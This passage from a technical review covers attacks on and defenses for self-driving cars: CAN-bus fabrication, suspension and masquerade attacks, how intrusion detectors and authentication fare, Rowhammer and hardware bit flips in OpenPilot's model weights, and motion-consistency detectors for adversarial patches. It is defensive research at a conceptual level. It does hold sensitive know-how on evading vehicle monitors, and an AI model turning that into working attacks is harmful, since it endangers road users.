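If an intruder makes the reported speed lower than the true speed, a driving model that receives both the speed and the camera images might detect the mismatch, because the road would move through the images faster than the reported speed implied. But the intruder may send the false speed only to the planner or the controller, where a defense inside the driving model cannot detect it.

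The other way is to change the command after the model produces it. The model might command hard braking while the intruder sends the brake ECU commands to brake gently or not at all. Tencent's researchers steered a Tesla by altering commands this way, and the Cal Poly Pomona group replaced steering values inside a small robot's software. Comparing the issued and executed commands may not reveal the change, because the report of the executed command often returns over the same bus.

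### What each attack leaves visible

Researchers usually divide attacks on a CAN bus into fabrication, suspension and masquerade (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026, *CAN We Trust Your Results?*). Suppose a wheel-speed message normally appears 100 times a second.

In a fabrication attack, the intruder adds false messages while the real ECU keeps sending true ones. The message count might rise from 100 a second to 200 or more, and the reported speed jumps back and forth between two values. Flooding the bus with high-priority messages is also a form of fabrication. In a suspension attack, the intruder stops the real ECU from sending messages, so the count falls to zero.

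A masquerade attack silences the real electronic control unit (ECU) and sends false messages in its place, with the same identifier and at the same rate, for example 100 a second. If the false speed readings also change smoothly, neither the timing nor the individual values look unusual.

| Attack | Message timing | Message content | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Extra messages | True and false values mixed together | Message counts or sudden jumps |
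| Suspension | Expected messages stop | Nothing false | A timer for each identifier |
| Masquerade | Normal | False but possibly plausible | Electrical traces of the sender, or a comparison with other data |

The electrical traces exist because each ECU produces slightly different voltages on the wires and has a clock that runs slightly fast or slow. A detector can learn these differences and raise an alarm when a wheel-speed message has the radio's electrical pattern. Detectors wired to both ends of the bus can locate the sender to within about 10 centimeters.

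Voltages change with conditions in the car, so the detector has to keep updating the patterns it has learned. An attacker can exploit these updates to introduce a false pattern gradually. An attacker can also imitate another ECU's clock by adjusting the timing of messages. A masquerade attack may cause a burst of errors when it silences the real ECU, which a monitor that counts errors could detect.

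### What 150 papers on CAN cover

*SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road*, by Serag, Tang and colleagues, reviews 150 papers on attacking and defending CAN. It groups the many different attackers assumed in those papers into three types, according to how much of an ECU's connection to the bus the attacker controls.

A "by-the-rules" attacker controls an ECU's software but can send only complete, valid messages through the ECU's normal CAN hardware. A "bit-banger" can put individual bits on the wires, which lets it break the protocol's rules or interfere with a message while another ECU is sending it. Sending individual bits once required special hardware, but researchers have since done it remotely on many ordinary ECUs. A "down-to-earth" attacker has physical access to the bus and attaches equipment that controls the voltages directly.

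Some defenses appear effective only because their designers assumed a weaker attacker. For example, ECUs do not all measure the voltage at the same instant, so a bit-banger can make two receivers read different data from one message. A monitor on the bus could then record a normal brake command while the brake ECU received a different one.

Research on defenses is also lopsided. Of the 107 papers that contributed a defense, 88 mainly protect integrity, meaning that messages are genuine and unaltered. Only 5 mainly protect availability, meaning that messages get through at all. Attack research is much more balanced, with 28 papers on integrity and 22 on availability. Serag and colleagues kept only the earliest paper on each idea, so these figures reflect the number of distinct ideas more than total effort.

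The review found effective defenses against 7 of 10 kinds of integrity attack, but none that stops a bit-banger from blocking or disrupting the bus. A monitor can easily detect a blocked bus because the expected messages stop, but restoring communication is difficult when every ECU shares the same two wires. One cheap remedy forces the attacking ECU to disconnect, but it works only if the attacker follows the protocol. If the attacker is using the brake ECU, disconnecting it could make matters worse because the car still needs it.

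### Newer buses have many of the same weaknesses

Replacing CAN would not solve most of these problems. Serag and colleagues traced the attacks to nine underlying causes and found only two that are unique to CAN and its successors, the way CAN handles errors and the way receivers sample each bit. Most of the others come from sharing one channel, vulnerable software or the attacker's access to the bus, and would affect other shared networks too.

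The researchers then used the written standards for three newer buses to predict which of 14 kinds of attack would work on them, but did not test the attacks on those buses. All 14 would probably work on CAN FD, an extended version of CAN. Either 11 or 14 would probably work on CAN XL, the newest version, depending on whether error handling is switched on. Ten would probably work on 10BASE-T1S, a form of Ethernet for vehicles. It also lacks the feature that lets a CAN monitor defend the bus by destroying a false message before receivers accept it.

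Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven previously unknown flaws in CAN XL, which the researchers confirmed on commercial hardware. CAN XL's core rules also retain every known weakness of the older versions. Five of the study's six researchers also worked on the review, so the study is not a fully independent check of the review's predictions. Still, the hardware tests are much stronger evidence than a reading of the standard.

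On a test setup that imitated a CAN XL vehicle network, an attacker could replace messages, take an electronic control unit (ECU) offline or send different data to different ECUs. Several of the attacks were faster and harder to detect than similar attacks on classic CAN. This matters for self-driving cars because the researchers expect CAN XL to become the main network for driver-assistance systems.

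All of these attacks require the attacker to control a computer on the internal network first. The study does not show that CAN XL makes it easier to break into a car. Few production vehicles use CAN XL yet, so there is time to change its rules. The researchers have proposed changes that would prevent several of the attacks, and one manufacturer has already released a fix for its device.

### How well do traffic monitors work?

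An intrusion detection system for CAN learns normal traffic patterns and raises an alarm when traffic deviates from them. Koltai and colleagues tested five such systems on seven public datasets. They trained each system only on normal traffic and mostly kept its default settings.

Three of the systems analyze the messages directly. FlowNGram learns the order in which identifiers usually appear. MBA-OCSVM learns a boundary around normal traffic from identifiers, message frequency and other statistics. AssocRules learns which vehicle states usually occur together, so it also uses the data in the messages. The other two, CANet and CANShield, decode the messages into signals such as speed and engine revolutions, then use neural networks to reconstruct those signals. They raise an alarm if a reconstruction differs too much from the actual signal.

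The table gives each system's Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely its alarms match the real attacks. A score of 100 is perfect, and 0 means the alarms are uncorrelated with the attacks. One dataset appears in three rows because it covers two cars and a laboratory test bench.

| Dataset | AssocRules | FlowNGram | MBA-OCSVM | CANet | CANShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIDS (Kia Soul) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.6 | – | – |
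| CIDv2 (Opel Astra) | 0.2 | 19.2 | 80.8 | – | – |
| CIDv2 (Renault Clio) | 88.4 | 22.0 | 85.3 | – | – |
| CIDv2 (test bench) | 45.3 | 26.3 | 80.6 | – | – |
| Car-Hacking (Hyundai Sonata) | 97.9 | 46.9 | 96.3 | – | – |
| CrySyS | 96.7 | 89.1 | 94.4 | 27.0 | 11.8 |
| DAGA (Volvo V40) | 56.2 | 99.6 | 10.1 | – | – |
| ROAD | 27.0 | 11.6 | 93.3 | 17.2 | 50.2 |
| SynCAN (synthetic) | – | – | – | 85.9 | 83.7 |

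Each system did well on the data its designers had used, but often much worse on other data. FlowNGram scored 99.6 on DAGA and 11.6 on ROAD. MBA-OCSVM was the most consistent of the five, yet it scored only 10.1 on DAGA. Which of these two systems looks better could therefore depend on the dataset used to test them.

Differences between cars explain part of this. The Opel and Renault recordings contain the same attacks, but AssocRules scored 88.4 on one car and 0.2 on the other, probably because the cars' normal network traffic differs. A carmaker could not assume that a detector tested on one car model would work on another.

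Some datasets also make detection artificially easy. In the Car-Hacking data, the car was parked during the attacks but moving when the researchers recorded normal traffic, so a detector might learn to recognize a parked car. SynCAN contains a few artificial signals that all behave similarly, while a real car's signals vary much more.

The choice of score can hide a failure too. Many papers report the F1 score, which is calculated from correct alarms, false alarms and missed attacks:

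F1 = 2 × correct alarms ÷ (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + missed attacks)

An F1 score does not count the normal traffic that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. AssocRules had an F1 score of 79.6% on OTIDS but a correlation score of zero. A system that raised an alarm on every sample would get the same F1 score if about two-thirds of the samples contained attacks. MBA-OCSVM's F1 score on DAGA was 97.8%, largely because nearly every one-second stretch of that recording contains an attack.

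Detection also varied widely by type of attack. Across the datasets, MBA-OCSVM had an average F1 score of 94.2% for flooding attacks but only 2.7% for replayed messages and 6.2% for suspension. None of the three message-based systems scored above 13.5% for suspension, which is surprising because a timer could detect when a regular message stops. One possible reason is that these systems mainly evaluate the messages that arrive, while much of the evidence of suspension is the absence of messages.

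Even these results may be optimistic. For systems that give each sample a suspicion score, Koltai and colleagues chose the alarm threshold with the best F1 score. This requires knowing which samples are attacks, information that a car on the road does not have. In a separate tuning experiment on ROAD, CANet detected fewer than half of the attack samples and raised alarms on 22–27% of the normal ones. The researchers did not test adaptive attackers. They recommend combining several simple detectors with different strengths.

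### Message authentication

Message authentication tries to stop receivers from accepting false messages. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message and a counter, then sends the code with the message. A receiver with the same key repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. An intruder without the key cannot calculate the right code, and the counter prevents the intruder from reusing an old message.

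This protection is already common. Wiemer, Mutter and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Ethernet* that hundreds of millions of automotive systems have used Secure Onboard Communication, a standard for authenticating messages inside vehicles. Several of the paper's authors work for Bosch or the chipmaker NXP, which supply parts for these networks.

The codes have to be short because a classic CAN message carries only 64 bits of data. AUTOSAR, the carmakers' software standard, suggests a 24-bit code, which leaves 40 bits for everything else. A random guess would match a 24-bit code about once in 16.8 million attempts, and the failed attempts would be easy to detect. Longer messages need a second transmission, and checking every code takes processing time that small ECUs may not have.

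Authentication does not protect availability. An intruder can silence an ECU or flood the bus without a valid authentication code, because the aim is to stop messages from getting through.

Sharing keys is harder. Several ECUs may need the wheel speed, and the simplest approach is to give them all the same key. But an attacker who compromises any one of them can use that key to impersonate the wheel-speed ECU. Giving each pair of ECUs its own key would prevent this, but a message for eight receivers would need eight authentication codes. Alternatively, a central monitor can share a different key with each ECU, check every message and destroy false ones in transit. *Caiba* (Wagner, Basels and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to authenticate the source of a broadcast message by flipping bits on the bus as the message passes.

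Newer standards have more room for authentication codes but do not solve the key-sharing problem. Serag and colleagues used formal verification, a mathematical check of a protocol's rules, to test the security extensions for CAN XL and automotive Ethernet. They found that both protect against an outsider without the keys but not against a compromised ECU that has them. The CAN XL extension is still in development, so the result for it could change.

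No way of assigning authentication keys helps if the attacker compromises the authorized sender. A compromised brake ECU can report full braking when the brakes are off. The message's identifier, timing, voltage pattern and authentication code are all correct, because the brake ECU did send it. If the reported value is also plausible, a detector that checks only these features cannot distinguish the message from a true one. To catch the false report, a detector has to compare it with the vehicle's physical behavior, for example by checking whether the car is slowing down.

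### Separating the network

Carmakers can also divide the network so that the radio and the brakes are on different buses. A small computer called a gateway connects the buses and passes only the messages that need to cross. A strict gateway would have made the Jeep attack much harder, because the intruders had to get from the radio to the controls.

Complete separation is impractical because systems in different parts of the car must share data. The gateway may have to pass the vehicle's speed from one bus to another, and it will also pass a false speed if the message is in the permitted format. Separate wires for every connection would be expensive and heavy. Serag and colleagues note that wiring is already a car's third-heaviest component, after the engine and chassis.

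Another design uses switches to disconnect part of the bus during an attack. This can stop an intruder who is blocking all communication, but it also cuts off every healthy ECU on the same section.

Separation offers the least protection when the attacker controls the driving computer, since the gateway has to let that computer steer and brake. The attacker's commands would come from the expected computer and carry valid authentication codes. If a hardware fault makes the driving computer calculate the wrong steering angle, the network would also authenticate that command and deliver it unchanged.

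## What happens when the computer running the model makes errors?

The driving computer can steer a car wrongly even if every sensor is accurate and nobody has tampered with the network. A number can change in memory, or a processor can get a calculation wrong. Engineers call a wrong result silent data corruption if the hardware doesn't signal an error.

Some of these errors are accidents. Cosmic radiation can flip bits in memory, as can running it at a low voltage to save power. Wear and manufacturing defects can leave part of a circuit permanently stuck at 0 or 1. Such errors are rare on any one chip but common across thousands of them. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of silent corruption every week or two while Google was training its Gemini models.

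Attackers can also flip bits deliberately. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed so closely that accessing one row very frequently can disturb the charges in neighboring rows. This effect, called Rowhammer, can let a program change data it has no permission to write.

How long an error lasts depends on where it occurs. A flipped bit in a processor register may spoil a single calculation, and one in a stored camera frame matters only until the next frame replaces it. A flipped bit in one of the model's weights affects every frame until the software reloads the model.

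### Why a robust model has no protection against altered weights

Adversarial training searches for weights that keep the model's error small even when an attacker changes the image:

choose the weights that minimize the largest error of model(image + small change, weights)

The training covers variations in the image but not changes to the finished weights, so it gives no reason to expect good answers after a weight changes.

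A flipped bit can also change a weight far more than an attack on the image can change a pixel. Pixel values range from 0 to 255, and most digital attacks move them by a few steps. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number in which some bits set the scale, like the exponent in scientific notation. Flipping the highest of those bits turns a weight of 0.05 into about 3,277, while flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes it by only about 0.00003.

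*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) measured the effect of four separate bit flips on five image-recognition models. Two of the flips changed the highest scale bit of a weight, and either one could cut the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80.26% to less than 0.1%. The other two changed the fraction and left the accuracy above 80%. These are the worst results from trying each flip on 50 different weights.

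Driving models may have even less room for error than models that label photographs. A labeling model gives the right answer as long as the right label has the highest score, even if the scores are somewhat distorted. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenPilot's model instead outputs physical quantities, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. Its last layers pass distortions straight into those numbers. The researchers did not test a model that had undergone adversarial training, so the argument against relying on it here is based on how the training works.

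### Random and selected flips in OpenPilot

In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported tests in which they flipped two bits in the weights of OpenPilot's model while it drove a simulated car. The car started at 35 miles an hour, 50 meters behind another vehicle. It then had to follow a curve, slow down, stop, or respond to a vehicle cutting in. Each closed-loop run lasted up to a minute. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome.

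| Flipped bits | Followed too closely | Left the lane | Hit the vehicle ahead | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random bits at a random time | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Selected bits at a random time | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Selected bits at a selected time | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

The 42.25% in the forward-collision hazard column includes runs in which the car followed too closely but did not hit anything. The selected flips still led to a collision of some kind in 85.5% of runs.

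Random flips did almost no harm because few individual weights matter much. Of the model's more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits, only a small share are dangerous to flip. This is reassuring about accidental errors, but the random trials flipped only the bit that sets a weight's sign, so they may understate the harm from accidental flips in other bits.

The tests with selected flips show how badly two wrong bits can affect the car, but not that anyone could cause those errors on the road. The researchers changed the weights in software, which let them choose any two bits and when to change them. They also ran the main tests on an old version of OpenPilot, 0.8.9. A smaller test on version 0.10.3 used two of the four scenarios and only selected flips meant to cause acceleration. These flips made the car follow too closely in 35% of runs and hit the vehicle ahead in 27.5%. On the old version,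 flips of the same type made the car follow too closely in 60% of runs across all four scenarios. The newer version may be less vulnerable, but the comparison is uncertain because the tests used different sets of scenarios.

OpenPilot is a driver-assistance system, so in a real car a human might take over, but there would be little time. One type of steering error produced a hazard in an average of 1.32 seconds. Zhao and colleagues also warn that corrupted weights can delay or suppress the system's hazard alerts.

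### How error-correcting memory works

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with the data. The memory system calculates these bits when it writes the data and tests them when it reads the data back.

In the common scheme, any two valid combinations of data and check bits differ in at least four places. If one bit flips, the stored combination is one change away from the correct one and at least three away from any other valid one, so the memory system can restore it. If two bits flip, the combination may be equally close to several valid ones, so the memory system can detect the error but cannot correct it. Three flips can leave the combination one change away from a valid but wrong one. The memory system then changes the data to that wrong value and raises no alarm.

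Zhao and colleagues tested double bit flips because this ECC scheme cannot correct them. ECC should still detect them, but it reports them to the hardware and the operating system. The driving software receives the report only if engineers have arranged to pass it on. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether OpenPilot would receive it, and in their simulations the corrupted model kept driving.

Some graphics chips (GPUs) respond more drastically to a double flip. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) explains that when one generation of NVIDIA GPUs detects a double flip, it aborts every running program and stays unusable until a reset. A car with such a chip would lose its driving model, but the rest of the system could notice the loss. However, *GPUThor* also found that programs could still use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the GPU stopped.

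### Deliberate flips in GPU memory

Until 2025, researchers had demonstrated Rowhammer mainly on the memory of ordinary processors. *GPUHammer* was the first demonstration on a separate graphics card. Lin and colleagues flipped eight bits in the parts of an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card's memory that they tested, and none on two other NVIDIA GPUs. Turning on error correction (ECC) stopped the attack, but ECC used 6.5% of the card's memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10%.

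*GPUThor*, published in August 2026 by a team that included the same three researchers, showed that ECC cannot correct every bit flip. With ECC off, four workstation GPU models had between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. These included 387 pairs that ECC could detect but not correct, and two triples that it could miss.

The researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because they rented the other cards from a cloud provider that did not offer the option. On the A6000, the attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one forced a reset. Some triple bit flips also corrupted data silently while ECC was on.

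Neither study tested an automotive computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that, according to NVIDIA, no flips appeared on cards with two other types of memory, so results from one kind of chip may not apply to another. NVIDIA's earlier advice to turn on ECC covered its Jetson line of small computers for robots and vehicles, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. That advice was a precaution and does not show that anyone has flipped bits on a Jetson. But other researchers have flipped bits in the low-power memory of mobile chips, so small embedded computers cannot be assumed to be safe.

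The attack is easy to run in a cloud service where strangers share a GPU. A car normally runs only the software its manufacturer installed, so the attacker would have to break into its computer first.

According to OSG (2026), which runs a shared pool of computers for researchers, NVIDIA still recommends ECC in its revised guidance, but not as a complete defense by itself, and advises operators to monitor the number of corrected and uncorrected errors. In the *GPUThor* results, the four cards had nearly 500 flips for every uncorrectable pair, which suggests that the number of corrected errors would usually rise well before a serious error occurred.

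### Errors in the calculation itself

ECC protects data in memory but does not check a processor's arithmetic. To study arithmetic errors, Tung and colleagues simulated the individual logic gates of a data-center GPU and forced them, one at a time, to stay at 0 or 1. About 25,000 cases ended in silent corruption and 28,000 in the GPU raising an error signal or hanging, so nearly half of the faults that had any effect gave no warning.

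Of the roughly 600 million corrupted values, only 1.01% were infinite or undefined (the result of an operation such as dividing zero by zero). Zeros made up 50.68%, often because the fault had stopped a calculation from running. The remaining 48.31% were ordinary numbers with the wrong value.

Range checks, which raise an alarm when a value is undefined or outside set limits, would miss many of these errors. A check for only infinite or undefined values would have missed 99% of the corrupted ones. Zeros would usually pass tighter limits too, because they are common inside neural networks. Many of the other wrong values would also pass, because the errors tended to change a number's fraction but not its scale.

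A missed error is not necessarily dangerous, though, because a small change in one number may not affect the steering. Larger errors are easier to catch, such as a weight that jumps from 0.05 to 3,277, so range checks are more useful against the largest errors than the 1% figure suggests. They would still miss a fault that replaced much of the model's internal data with zeros. Faults in the circuits that schedule the GPU's work often corrupted 20–75% of a processing unit's output, mostly by replacing it with zeros.

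In a simulated data-center GPU with permanent defects, fewer than 40% of corrupted values had only one flipped bit, whereas earlier studies of ordinary processors put the share at 72–98%. Engineers who test a defense by flipping one bit per value may therefore overestimate how well it would work on a GPU. An automotive chip with brief, radiation-induced errors could behave differently.

### Calculation errors on a Jetson computer

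*ADDT* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested how computing errors affect driving. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, a Jetson Xavier ran the driving software while a second computer simulated the car and the road. The researchers flipped bits in the Jetson's processor and GPU during perception, planning and control calculations.

Errors in the control program did the most harm, and errors in perception did the least. On a sharp turn, the car succeeded in 90.67% of runs with one fault in the control program and 66.90% with five. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026), a later study on the same test system, also found that control errors were the most harmful, because they directly affect how the car moves. Planning errors mattered more during overtaking, which depends on timely decisions.

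These results are compatible with the OpenPilot study, in which errors in the learned model caused most runs to end in a crash, because the two studies tested different kinds of errors. The Jetson tests injected errors into individual calculations, and a new camera frame can soon replace a bad perception result. In the OpenPilot study, the corrupted weights remained in place, and the researchers had selected them for the harm they would do.

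In Yuan and Kurdahi's modular system, the most harmful errors occurred in the control program, which is an ordinary controller with no learned model. A model-level defense does not monitor that program.

### Lost and late frames

A computer can also cause failures by processing correct data too late or not at all. When Yu and colleagues dropped a share of the camera frames, performance fell far more in overtaking than in other maneuvers. Yuan and Kurdahi report results for a simple end-to-end model that steers directly from camera images. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

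| System and maneuver | 1% of frames dropped | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, following a vehicle | 99.58% | 99.58% | 97.92% | 94.16% |
| Modular, sharp turn | 100% | 99.58% | 96.25% | 88.75% |
| Modular, overtaking | 97.08% | 87.50% | 73.75% | 54.58% |
| End-to-end, lane following | 100% | 100% | 94.16% | 90.33% |
| End-to-end, sharp turn | 98.39% | 98.39% | 92.58% | 84.60% |

An overtaking car has to track other moving vehicles, so it has less tolerance for gaps than the slow robots at Cal Poly Pomona.

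Using several cameras might also make a small loss of frames more serious. One version of the Jetson system uses six. If each camera lost 10% of its frames independently, all six images would be available only 53% of the time. Yuan and Kurdahi do not say whether the cameras lost frames independently, so this is only a possible explanation.

Yuan and Kurdahi also had a language model write new versions of these tests, in which overtaking success fell from 94.83% to 62.33% as the loss rose from 1% to 10%. This is weak confirmation, because the two studies share authors and equipment, and the language model had learned from tests based on the earlier ones.

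The researchers removed the frames deliberately, so the results show the effect of missing frames, not how often a faulty computer would lose them. Even without a fault, the Jetson could fall behind. Yu and colleagues found that processing took more than 100 milliseconds when a frame contained more than 40 objects. The cameras deliver a frame every 100 milliseconds, so on a crowded street the computer might not finish one frame before the next arrives. The perception software tolerates only a limited delay, and the tests counted any frame delayed beyond that limit as lost.

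### What each defense covers and costs

| Defense | What it can catch | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One or two flips in a block of data | Calculation errors and some triple flips | 6.5% of memory and a 3–10% slowdown on an A6000 |
| Range check | Undefined or extremely large values | Zeros and plausible wrong values | A comparison for each value checked |
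| Weight checksum | Changes to the stored weights | Calculation errors, and flips in frames or commands | Reading every weight at each check |
| Duplicate computation | Results that differ between copies | Errors that the copies share | Two copies to detect an error, three to correct it |
| Watchdog timer | Programs that stop or run late | Wrong results that arrive on time | Very little |

A weight checksum works like the hash that Tsai and colleagues used on the QCar's model files, but it covers the weights in working memory. The computer periodically recalculates it and compares it with a trusted copy. A 32-bit checksum would miss about one in 4.3 billion random changes. Lin and colleagues list checksums among the proposed defenses for neural networks but do not measure how well they work.

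A check that compares the model's weights with a trusted copy has to read the weights in working memory, because a bit flipped there leaves the stored files unchanged. It also has to run often, since a bad weight can cause a hazard in little more than a second. A computer that reads 100 gigabytes a second could check 10 million two-byte weights in 0.2 milliseconds, or 10 billion in 0.2 seconds. An attacker who could also alter the trusted copy could defeat the check.

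Repeating a computation can catch the arithmetic errors that a checksum misses. According to Tung and colleagues, detecting an error by comparing two results takes twice the original computation, and correcting one by majority vote takes three times as much. The extra computation is substantial for a large perception network but small for a simple controller, which does far less arithmetic.

Duplicate computation works only if the copies are separate. If both run on the same defective circuit, they may make the same mistake, and if they share one set of weights in memory, a flipped bit in those weights affects both. Duplicate computation also does not protect against an altered road sign or a false sensor reading, because both copies would receive the same misleading data and produce the same wrong answer.

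A watchdog timer restarts a program or switches to a fallback if the program does not send a signal in time. It can catch a hung processor or a GPU that has shut down after a memory error. It would not catch the flipped weights in the OpenPilot study, because changing a weight's value does not change how long the computation takes.

A watchdog can also miss scattered frame loss. Suppose it triggers after half a second without a new frame, which means five lost frames in a row at 10 frames a second. If 10% of frames are lost at random, it would trigger only about once every three hours, yet the same rate of loss made 45% of the overtaking attempts fail.

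## Which checks across layers have been tested, and what did they catch?

Checksums, watchdog timers and traffic monitors each watch one part of a vehicle, so they can miss an attack that leaves that part looking normal. A consistency check compares two pieces of evidence that should agree and raises an alarm when they conflict. The evidence might be an object's label and the way it moves, or a braking command and the car's actual deceleration. These checks are most useful when one attacker would struggle to falsify both sources.

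### Labels that do not fit the movement

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, which looks for objects that the perception software has mislabeled. If an attack makes the software label the car ahead as a person, the vehicle might brake hard on a highway, even though the car ahead still moves like a car.

PercepGuard checks an object detector's label against the boxes the detector draws around the object in successive frames. It reduces each box to its center coordinates, height and width. A small neural network with a memory of earlier frames uses these numbers, without the image, to estimate what kind of object would produce them. If the estimate differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

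PercepGuard ignores the image, so it can catch attacks that contain no adversarial pattern. In one test, the researchers placed real pictures of other things over objects in recorded scenes. An older detector missed these attacks because it looks for abnormal behavior inside the neural network, which ordinary pictures do not cause.

PercepGuard raised false alarms for 5% of objects in recorded driving and 8% in simulation. At the 5% rate, a car with 20 objects in view would wrongly flag one on average, so it could not brake at every alarm.

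PercepGuard detected at least 99.6% of attacks by attackers who did not know about it. Adaptive attacks, designed to evade it, changed the label and also distorted the boxes, for example by making a car's box tall and narrow like a person's. Detection fell to 98.7% for a small patch and 85.7% for the largest, which could cover the whole back of most cars in the recordings.

To make such attacks harder, a second version of PercepGuard also uses the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. Suppose a tall, narrow box stays in the middle of the frame while the car drives at 30 miles an hour. Whatever is in the box must also be moving at about 30 miles an hour, so it is probably not a pedestrian. The basic version of PercepGuard is a model-level defense because it uses only the perception software's output. Adding the speeds makes it a cross-layer detector. The table shows how often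 the version with speeds caught adaptive attacks in simulation, depending on which sensors the attacker controlled.

| Sensors under the attacker's control | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Camera, lidar and speed sensor | 72.7% |

Losing the lidar made little difference, because a growing box already shows that the car is approaching the object. The car's own speed mattered much more. Man and colleagues argue that a speed sensor is hard to attack because the attacker has to be within a few centimeters of it. But an intruder on the in-vehicle network could falsify the speed message without going near the sensor, and they excluded such intruders from their study.

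The improvement from 85.7% to 99.4% may also overstate how much the speeds help. The lower figure comes from recorded driving and the higher one from simulation, so the change of data could explain part of the difference. The same problem affects the results for attackers who could alter most of the scene with a simulated projector. PercepGuard caught 42.4% of those attacks in recorded driving without the speeds and 96.9% in simulation with them.

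The researchers also tested PercepGuard with real vehicles. They showed images on a monitor on the back of a truck, or projected them onto the truck, and followed it in a car with a dashcam. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 miles an hour, which is a plausible speed for a pedestrian. The researchers analyzed the videos afterward, so they did not test how a car would respond to an alarm.

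PercepGuard needs about five frames to reach a decision, which Man and colleagues convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. However, the driving data they used contain only five frames a second, so five frames span most of a second. Objects move much less in 0.17 seconds, so the test does not show that five frames would be enough at 30 frames a second.

### Retests and later designs

PercepGuard did less well in other researchers' tests. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports that it had an F1 score of 0.781 on 147 attack sequences, slightly below the 0.812 to 0.834 of the defense the paper proposes. A later retest found a detection rate of 95.9%, close to the original result, but a false alarm rate of 23.3%. In their own tests, Man and colleagues had also found that PercepGuard raised false alarms for 17% of objects when they trained it in simulation and tested it on recorded driving.

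The 23.3% figure comes from *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which presents a competing detector. The paper found that PercepGuard often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles. Some attacks also made the perception software lose an object for a few frames. When the object reappeared, it seemed to have jumped, and PercepGuard treated the jump as high speed.

PhySense estimates an object's 3D size, surface texture, behavior, and interactions with other objects, such as following the car ahead. It uses these clues to choose a label, then compares that label with the detector's. Size matters most, since without it PhySense chose the correct label for 70.2% of attacked objects, compared with 98.3% with all four clues.

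PhySense detected more than 99% of attacks in two recorded driving datasets and one simulated dataset, with false alarm rates between 0% and 5.2%. Most of its mistakes confused cars with trucks, which rarely matters for safety. Processing took an average of 0.037 seconds, but this was on a server with a powerful graphics card. In simulation, this delay changed the car's path by less than three centimeters on average in each direction.

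Yu and colleagues tried three kinds of adaptive attack on PhySense. Of the patterns designed to disrupt its analysis of texture and behavior, 12% got past it at least once, as did 7% of those designed around its final answers. The third kind never succeeded. The attacks usually failed because the perception software and PhySense did not keep making the same mistake as the object moved. They acknowledge that an attacker with more time and computing power could do better.

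The researchers also recorded 8.6 hours of driving with a Tesla Model 3, including drives behind vehicles that carried printed, displayed or projected patterns. PhySense did almost as well on these recordings as on the other data, with a slight drop when passing traffic blocked the view. As with PercepGuard, the researchers analyzed the recordings afterward, so the detector had no influence on the Tesla.

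Most of PhySense's clues come from the same camera, so a false image could corrupt several of them at once. AD², a camera-only detector from Sahu and colleagues, has the same limit. Adding more features makes an attack harder to design, but it does not provide a second source that the attacker cannot reach.

Other papers apply motion checks to different attacks. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) validates an object by estimating its component parts. The paper reports that adaptive attacks had to be 30 times as strong as those in earlier work on object tracking. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) detects sensor spoofing by checking consistency across space and time.

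*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares the objects a lidar detects with those predicted from earlier motion. A false car that suddenly appears in the middle of the road should fail this test. The paper leaves for later work a stronger attack in which the false car persists and moves over many frames. This gap matters because Zhang and colleagues consider such an attack the more practical way to make a car brake.

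Checks on labels and tracks also need a detected object to examine. If an attack hides a pedestrian from the first frame onward, there is no bounding box whose movement they can check.

### Commands and the vehicle's response

PercepGuard has to learn from examples how other road users move. For the car itself, engineers can write equations. Given the current speed, the steering angle and the braking command, a physical model can predict what the sensors should measure a moment later. The difference is called the residual:

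r = measured value − predicted value

Residuals are rarely zero, because roads have bumps and sensors have noise. An alarm for every small residual would never stop sounding, while an alarm only for very large ones would miss a moderate error that persists. Many detectors therefore keep a running total, called a cumulative sum:

new total = max(0, old total + |r| − b)

Here |r| is the size of the residual, and b is an allowance for ordinary error. The total rises when residuals exceed the allowance and falls toward zero otherwise. The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, τ.

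Suppose a detector checks a car's reported position ten times a second, with an allowance of 10 centimeters and a threshold of 50 centimeters. If the reported position jumps sideways by 1 meter, the running total rises from 0 to 90 centimeters and triggers an alarm immediately. If every residual is 20 centimeters, the total grows by 10 centimeters per check and passes the threshold on the sixth check, after 0.6 seconds.

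In *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) derived a model of each vehicle from its physical properties, its control software and the laws of physics. They called the relationships in this model control invariants and added a check of them to the control program. On 11 robotic vehicles, including drones and a ground rover, the checks detected attacks on sensors, on signals to the actuators and on the controller's settings.

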